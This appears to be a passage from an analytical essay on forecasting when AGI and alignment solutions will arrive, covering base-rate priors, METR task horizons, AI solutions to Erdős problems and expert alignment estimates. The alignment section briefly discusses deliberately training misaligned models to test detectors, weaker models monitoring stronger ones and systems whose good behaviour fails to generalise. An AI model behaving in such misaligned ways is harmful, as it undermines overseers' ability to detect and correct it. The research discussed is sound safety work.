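The unit of a trial can matter even more. Counting months instead of years barely changes the forecasts from 2026. But Davidson finds that if a trial is one researcher's work for a year, the chance by 2036 rises from 20 percent to 71 percent. This is because the field has been growing so fast that most of the researcher-years up to 2036 were still to come when he made the calculation.

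Laplace's rule also gives implausibly high chances of early success. With yearly trials, it would have given the Dartmouth researchers an even chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99 percent. These figures are so high because the rule treats all values of p as equally plausible at the start, which amounts to expecting an ambitious project to be easy.

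The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same formula in 1993 without assuming a yearly chance. If something is observed at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 50 percent chance that its remaining life is between one-third and three times its current age. For a search that began in 1956, that range is 23 to 210 more years. The chance that a search n years old ends within the next m years is m/(n + m), which also gives 26 percent for the next 25 years.

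Gott's argument fails if the observer isn't living at a random moment in the wait. A comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that many more people wonder about AI's arrival near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of them live within one doubling time of the end, so the remaining wait is probably shorter than the elapsed time suggests. However, this holds only if interest keeps growing until the problem is solved. People could have reasoned the same way during any earlier AI boom, and interest in AI has collapsed before.

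### Davidson's starting assumptions

Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lowers the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, his preferred version gives m / (N + n + m − 1) as the chance of success within m more trials after n failures. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

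| Chance in the first year | By 2036, from 2020 (Davidson) | Within 25 years of 2026 | Within 100 years of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 26% | 58% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 6% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2% | 9% |

The last two columns apply his formula to 2026. The results depend nearly entirely on the first-year chance, so Davidson estimates it by comparing AGI with four groups of cases. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusts for having picked successes. He also considers how often technologies transform work and society, and how many such technologies could plausibly arrive in one decade. The fourth group is mathematical conjectures, which give a first-year chance of about 1/170 using AI Impacts' estimate. Davidson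 thinks this group has the best data of the four but is the least relevant to AGI.

From all this he chooses a starting yearly chance of 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, though he calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak. Past failure hardly changes a chance this low, since seventy failed years reduce it only to 1/370. So someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade can't base that view mainly on the failures since 1956, and must have started from the expectation that the work would take centuries.

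Davidson then counts effort instead of years. In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. The percentages reflect the idea that nobody knows even roughly how much work is needed, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is as likely to succeed as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year, while the number of researchers in all American research and development had typically grown by 4.3 percent. AI therefore had more trials each year than an ordinary field, which raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

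In another version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system. This gives a 15 percent probability of AGI by 2036, partly because Davidson puts half the weight on a recent start date. His final estimate combines all three kinds of trial and assigns an initial 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible. The result is 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1 to 18 percent by 2036 and 5 to 35 percent by 2100.

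A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, calls the method "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. But the method doesn't need a literal first trial. A first-year chance of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years of starting, and a forecaster can expect that without believing that anything special happened in 1956. The forecaster still has to choose 299 years over 99 or 999, though, and the four comparisons don't narrow the choice much.

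The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, as Davidson acknowledges, so he tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In these models, the chance of success is almost zero at first, then rises and eventually declines. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because they don't specify how many steps remain. A forecaster who knew how many steps remained could make a much better estimate.

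Davidson deliberately leaves that kind of knowledge out. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI did not yet exist, and asks what that person should believe. They would not know that computers can now write programs and hold conversations. Hanson tries to use this sort of evidence in his estimates of fractional progress, which have the problems described earlier. Davidson intended his figures as a starting point for people to adjust, so quoting 20 percent by 2100 as a complete forecast would be a misuse.

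### When AI systems attempt open problems

Past base rates are a poor guide when the way problems get solved changes. The number of mathematicians has grown enormously, which might have raised each open conjecture's chance of being solved in a given year. But the number of conjectures grew too, so the attention each received may have stayed about the same. Hisano and Sornette couldn't detect an increase in productivity in their data. AI systems can now attempt hundreds of open problems at once, so a shortage of attention limits progress much less than it did.

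Many of the recent attempts concern the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them before he died in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing about the failures. Successes have also been misreported. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found published solutions. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, said that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Any hazard rate calculated from such a list will be too low if some of its open problems already have solutions.

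*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how many problems the models attempted as well as how many they solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a leading journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four solved none.

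Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. One of these was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. Astra showed that the largest member can be smaller than Erdős had conjectured. The problem had been open for 95 years, and the cheaper of Astra's two disproofs took 27 hours and cost $405.

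A single success rate is a poor description of a varied set of problems. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. Overall, about 7 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 7 percent chance of success, the probability of six successes in six attempts would be less than one in eight million. Some problems were evidently within Astra's reach and most weren't, at least at that budget and with the requirement to write the proof in Lean. Another hundred attempts by Astra on one of the 56 it failed on might achieve nothing, even though a better model might solve it at once.

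On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described AI breakthroughs on such problems as "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, someone would solve one of the 68 about every eighteen months. Seventeen in about three months is roughly a hundred times what that rate predicts, so the old rate no longer applies to this list.

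Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release, and the company may have held some of them for a while before publishing. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results and written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it judged significant enough. That is about nine groups of results per hundred problems, but some results are only partial solutions.

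Mathematicians have not finished checking the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean version. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

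Even when Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten earlier OpenAI results. The manuscripts can also be hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

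Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Researchers could then compare solved and unsolved problems by age, field and previous effort, much as Hisano and Sornette tried to do for conjectures that people had worked on. Without that list, they can't tell whether the model mostly solved neglected problems or made equal progress on those that many experts had attempted. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the release solves none of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which include P versus NP and each carry a $1 million prize.

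The new rate is no safer to extrapolate than the old one. If solvers kept solving a quarter of the remaining Erdős conjectures every three months, only about five of the 68 would still be open after two more years. But the easiest are usually solved first, and the 51 left in October were still unsolved after OpenAI's release. A faster rate in mathematics also wouldn't carry over directly to human-level AI. A model working on a conjecture in Lean has an exact statement of the goal and an automatic check on every proposed proof, while researchers trying to build human-level AI have neither.

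## Can measured trends give a date?

A trend extrapolation uses a record of progress on the problem itself, so it needs no comparison with other problems. Researchers fit a growth rate to a measured series and calculate when the series would reach a threshold at that rate. The threshold is the value at which the problem would count as solved. Researchers can measure the series and its past growth, but they have to judge whether the growth will continue and where the threshold lies.

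Growth can stop, however long it has lasted. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Population growth had been accelerating, but its rate began to fall within about ten years. The predicted date has now passed, and the world population is about eight billion.

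### Computing power and the brain

Hans Moravec's extrapolation failed instead because its threshold for human-level AI was wrong. In his 1988 book, he estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ calculations a second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, and by 2010 the fastest were a hundred times faster than that, but human-level AI didn't follow.

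In 2005, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He allowed extra years for researchers to learn from the brain how to write the software, and arrived at 2029. A factor of a thousand is only ten doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, it changes the date by ten years. A forecaster can therefore get the threshold badly wrong without moving the date much, provided that a lack of computing power is what prevents human-level AI.

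Present AI systems get their abilities from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She took 10¹⁵ operations a second as a central estimate for the brain and assumed the AI would need somewhat more to run. She then compared its training with several biological processes, the "anchors", and gave each a weight.

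| Anchor | What the training resembles | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network of about the brain's size with present methods | 65% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

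The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The three neural network versions differ in how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, and longer waits make training more expensive. Cotra then projected the price of computation, improvements in algorithms and the largest sum anyone would spend on one training run. She used these projections to calculate, for each year, the chance that someone could afford the training.

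Her median was about 2050, or 2052 in the version that Epoch AI's review reports. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Much of that ten-year change came from a lower threshold than she had pictured, because she now thought AI might transform the world once it could automate AI research. Among her other reasons, forms of training that need less compute seemed more likely to be enough.

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and the weights given to them are a matter of opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that nobody can infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also pointed out that the median was about thirty years away, as AI forecasts often are. The lifetime anchor has since been partly tested, because the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations by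 about 2022 without producing human-level AI, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

### How METR measures task length

METR's series tracks what AI systems can do instead of the hardware they run on. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an AI system attempt all the tasks, and fits a curve to the system's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent task horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research and took people between one second and 16 hours.

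In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave three growth rates, depending on where the fit begins.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In that table, the task horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Understanding AI, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 in January. At that time, the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts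 for software engineering felt "much too conservative".

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which is nearly four doublings, or almost a year of progress at the fast rate and two years at the slow one. The tasks also fall into about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so they amount to fewer than 228 independent tests.

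The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The revision cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar work, even by accident. One reply was that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other data sets. That seems to defend the overall trend well, but any particular doubling time less well.

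In a statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length grows from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth since 2023 came from crossing this easier range. But OpenAI's o1 was already past it in December 2024, with a task horizon of 40 minutes. Horizons then grew to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months, so the easier range can't explain the fast growth in 2025.

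In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

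### From sixteen hours to a year of work

To get a date from this series, a forecaster has to choose what task horizon would count as a solution. Suppose it is a full working year, about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. That would take 1.7 years if each doubling takes 89 days, and 3.7 years if each takes 196. Starting from May 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours between early 2028 and early 2030.

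| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| One year | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Ten years | 10.3 | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| A hundred years | 13.6 | 3.3 years | 7.3 years |

Nobody knows whether a machine that can do a year's work alone is a human-level AI, but in the table, even a threshold a hundred times higher delays the date by less than four years. For practical purposes, Sarma and colleagues suggest a lower threshold. They think planners should reconsider longer forecasts once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves.

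As it stands, this calculation cannot produce either of the usual long estimates. Seven doublings would take 25 years only if each took about three and a half years, more than six times as long as at the slow rate, and they would take a century only if each took 14 years. Someone who accepts METR's measurements and still expects to wait that long must think either that growth will slow sharply or that the tasks leave out what matters.

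There is a fair case that growth will slow somewhat. *METR Time Horizons*, which puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, attributes it to companies' greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Companies could expand this quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computation, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post's author therefore expects a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, but still has a median of three years for AGI. Returning to the rate since 2019 would add about two years to the example, far fewer than twenty. Exponential trends can also last. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* points out.

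### What the tasks leave out

Gary Marcus objects that 50 percent success is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he says that reliability is the main problem with present AI, and that a programmer's real job may mean overseeing projects for months or years. At 80 percent success, METR's longest task horizon in spring 2026 was 3.1 hours instead of 16, a difference of 2.4 doublings, which sets the date back by seven to fifteen months. If the same curve held up to 99 percent, the task horizon would be only about four minutes, and AI would reach a working year at that reliability in 3.6 to 8 years. The extrapolation to 99 percent is shaky because a few faulty tasks could distort it, but requiring higher reliability doesn't seem enough by itself to make the wait decades long.

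The gaps are larger for other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that task horizons for computer use that depends on reading the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models see poorly. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed about two minutes. A gap of 100 times is less than seven doublings, so closing it would take at most four years if these abilities grew as fast as programming does. If they grow much more slowly, the wait could be far longer, and the programming trend can't be used to estimate it.

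There are reasons to expect slower growth elsewhere. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. METR's tasks are also scored by a program, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists this among the differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges. The others are that systems don't have to cooperate or compete with others, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that METR's chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. This seems too strong, because employers do pay for software, but he is right that these differences all make the tasks easier.

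In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the trend with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that extrapolated task horizons at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its real research work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. More importantly, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If the gap means that real work needs twelve doublings instead of seven to reach a working year, and each doubling takes two years, the wait would be 24 years. That would be a reasoned estimate in the 20–30 year range, but four months of one company's data are weak evidence for two-year doublings.

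For some work, nobody yet knows how many more doublings are needed. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers can't fit a curve to a task when every attempt fails, so this sort of judgement could be one improvement away or thirty years away. Such judgement matters a lot for dating human-level AI, because choosing what to investigate is part of research.

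### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project starts with the task horizon and continues past a working year. Its model estimates when AI will be able to take over a leading company's programming. It then calculates how much the automated programmers would speed up AI research, and how soon that would lead to a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can replace the best human researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the *AI 2027* scenario, this feedback takes AI past human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028.

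The dates have moved in both directions since then.

| When | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Model's date for automated coding | May 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | December 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
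| November 2026 | Lifland's median for the same | 2027 |

The rows describe different events, so only rows for the same event are comparable. Isshiki (一色) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December model forecast superintelligence in July 2034, and that its dates were about four years later than the previous model's. Less than a year later, Lifland moved his median to a date about three years earlier.

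Kokotajlo also lowered the task horizon he assumed automated coding would require, from three years of work to one. This threefold reduction equals 1.6 doublings, which would bring the date forward by about five months at the fast rate and ten at the slow one. Changes in the assumed growth rate matter more, especially in a model where faster AI research raises the growth rate again.

The largest recent change followed METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Scores on the company's own index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, which surprised people who follow the subject closely. Kokotajlo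 had given it about a 4 percent chance, according to thezvi, whose *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's own team had not expected it.

The evidence is weaker than such a quick change of mind suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic also withheld from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't examine it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

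If each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner, on average, the date of runaway growth would be hard to forecast even with perfect data. Li and colleagues study a mathematical model of this feedback. Suppose a forecaster knows every quantity in the model and expects runaway growth in 20 months, give or take five. When two months remain, the uncertainty will still be a quarter of the wait, or about two weeks either way. Real forecasters don't know how strong the feedback is, which makes very long waits more likely. If the feedback may be very weak, the chance of waiting longer than a given time eventually falls only in inverse proportion to that time, so a wait of more than a century would be a quarter as likely as one of more than 25 years. The paper presents these as mathematical results, not as a forecast for AI.

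### Longer estimates that take the trends into account

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has seen the same measurements, and his median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045, according to Forethought. He argues that growing computing power has driven much of AI's progress and that companies can't keep increasing their spending on it at the recent rate for long. He also thinks that present systems lack abilities that benchmarks barely test, such as working coherently on a project for months, and he doubts that AI researchers could speed up their own field much without more computing power for experiments.

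METR's findings at Anthropic weaken that last doubt somewhat, because progress sped up there without faster growth in training computation. They don't address his argument about missing abilities, because Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check. His estimate is also closer to the 2027 dates than it looks. In 2023 Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo each gave a probability distribution for when AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs, and the three distributions overlapped considerably. By early 2026, Erdil had moved his earlier and Kokotajlo had moved his later.

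In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord doesn't try to decide between them. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80 percent chance that the wait will be between 3 and 100 years. He gives about a 20 percent chance that it will arrive in the next five years and a 10 percent chance that it will take more than a century. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work was also wide, with a 10 percent chance within a year, a median of 2030, and a 10 percent chance of more than 25 years. Ord thinks that quoting only the median wait of "4 years" would hide most of what Kokotajlo believes. This is sensible advice about reporting forecasts, but a range of 3 to 100 years fits almost any outcome, so it will be hard to tell from events whether Ord chose it well.

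The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median is 2050, also had access to METR's chart. So did the forecasters on Metaculus, whose median moved later while the growth METR measured was speeding up. As of February 2026, the Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. According to 80,000 Hours, both dates were two years later than a year before. The median had therefore moved from about six years away to about seven.

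These forecasters may have doubted the trend, but they were also answering a different question. One of the four conditions in Metaculus' definition of AGI is general robotic ability, where progress has been slower. The definition doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. An AI system could therefore do a year's worth of programming alone without meeting the definition, or meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

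## How long would solving alignment take, and what are the estimates based on?

Far fewer people have estimated when alignment will be solved than when human-level AI will arrive, and they mean different things by "solved". In the least demanding sense, alignment is solved when current systems behave acceptably, and the date depends mostly on how much bad behaviour developers will accept. Developers also have to repeat their tests for each new model.

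A harder version of the alignment problem requires a method that keeps working on AI systems more capable than people. Current training methods depend on people judging whether a system has done well, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. If superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, arrives in 2060, nobody can fully test a method on it before then, even if someone devises the right one in 2030.

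The third meaning of "solved" is that there is a proof, or that scientists agree the problem is solved. A proof might never come, because nobody knows whether one is possible. Agreement could come long after a working method, or before it if the experts are wrong. So a researcher could say without contradiction that alignment is nearly solved, that solving it will take at least as long as building superintelligence, and that a proof may never come.

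### OpenAI's four-year deadline

The only prominent plan with a date aimed to solve alignment in both the second and third meanings. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. According to a footnote, the goal included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. Leike thought this was probably more than humanity had ever spent on alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

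The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to work out how to align a smarter system. To check whether they could trust this automated researcher, they would search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. Leike wanted to automate 99 percent or more of the tasks in alignment research. If people had to do only one task in a hundred, the same staff could do up to a hundred times as much work.

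In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP, Leike told Filan (2023) that the four-year deadline was ambitious but felt achievable, and that it was soon enough for a solution to be useful even if AI progressed very fast. These are good reasons for setting a deadline, but they aren't evidence that the work takes four years. Leike set the intermediate goals by working backwards from the end date, much as Turing assumed fifty years and calculated how many programmers he would need.

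| Due | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Know which techniques to use, with mostly engineering left to do | OpenAI had dissolved the team a year earlier |
| Mid-2026 | Automated alignment researcher mostly finished | AI agents did well on problems that a benchmark can score |
| Mid-2027 | Core technical problems solved | Not yet due |

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team ten months after forming it. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised computing power, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic and said in 2026 that the problem was solvable but not solved. With about half a year left, the goal looks almost certain to be missed, at least by the standard in OpenAI's footnote. Missing it would be weak evidence about whether four years would have been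 enough, because OpenAI abandoned the plan so early.

Leike had also made the deadline depend on how fast AI progressed. If progress was slow, the automated researcher would come later, but it would also be needed later, so the plan could run years behind schedule and still finish in time.

### Years and attempts

Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a longer estimate three months before OpenAI's announcement. In an essay for TIME, he wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. Making superhuman intelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could "very reasonably take at least half that long". That means at least 30 years, or 2053 at the earliest. The 60 years describe how long it took to build AI, which is a different problem, and Yudkowsky didn't explain why he took half of them. He had criticised Ajeya Cotra's forecast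 partly because its date was about thirty years away, and his own estimate is open to the same criticism.

He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the number of years matters less than whether people can try again after a failure. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book about artificial superintelligence (ASI), they write that humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. They think people would very likely settle on a wrong theory, even with three hundred years, if they couldn't see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

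Forecasts based on a hazard rate assume that researchers can carry on after each failure, so they don't apply if the first failure kills everyone. Suppose that each attempt to align a superhuman system has a 10 percent chance of success, and that researchers make one attempt every two years. If they can keep trying, the chance of at least one success over a century is 99.5 percent. If the first failure kills everyone, the chance is 10 percent however long people wait, unless they use the time to improve the theory.

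Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that waiting would improve the theory enough, and they cite a historical example. For more than a thousand years, astronomers agreed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and that consensus began to weaken only after Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through his telescope. The example shows that experts can agree on a wrong theory for centuries when they lack decisive observations. But it is a single case, chosen because the experts were wrong, and it is not enough to derive either the hundred-year or the three-hundred-year figure.

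The main disagreement is whether experiments on weaker systems can provide the decisive observations. If they can, researchers have already been able to try again after failed attempts.

### The case that most of the work is done

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers who think alignment is solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and he expects current strategies to be enough. One of his reasons is that systems trained on huge amounts of human writing have picked up an understanding of human values. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could teach a machine to understand human values.

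His other reason is that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. He thinks no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than the models before them.

The second reason is stronger, since a system can understand what people value without acting on it. However, that reason relies on progress staying smooth and would be much weaker if AI systems began to speed up AI research sharply.

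David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has changed his mind in the same direction. In January 2026 he lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He finds current models better aligned than he had anticipated and has hopes for methods in which weaker but aligned models monitor stronger ones. He could hold this view of the risk without expecting anyone to solve alignment by a particular date.

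Leike objects that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because present models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how well present methods work on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to start failing once AI systems are smarter than people, although basic techniques for using AI to supervise AI have worked better than he expected.

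Greenblatt also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce it to 7 percent. Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" and won't do so without regulation. If they are right, forecasting when alignment will be solved also requires forecasting budgets and laws.

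Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who co-founded the research non-profit Resolution, doubts that good behaviour will carry over to smarter systems. He cites a model that his team at DeepMind trained to avoid racist statements, mostly while it answered factual questions. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. They could correct the model and try again, but Irving fears that a serious failure in a superhuman system might be irreversible.

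In June 2026 Irving said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but that it might take 10 to 20. These figures estimate how long we have to solve alignment, and he didn't estimate how long solving it would take. He thinks the companies' plans could work, but he sees no strong argument that they will, and he wants governments to slow AI development now. That suggests he doubts two or three years are enough. He also thinks AI could speed up theoretical work on alignment, since models can already propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs.

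### What automated researchers have shown

Researchers at Anthropic have begun to test whether AI can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, built agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

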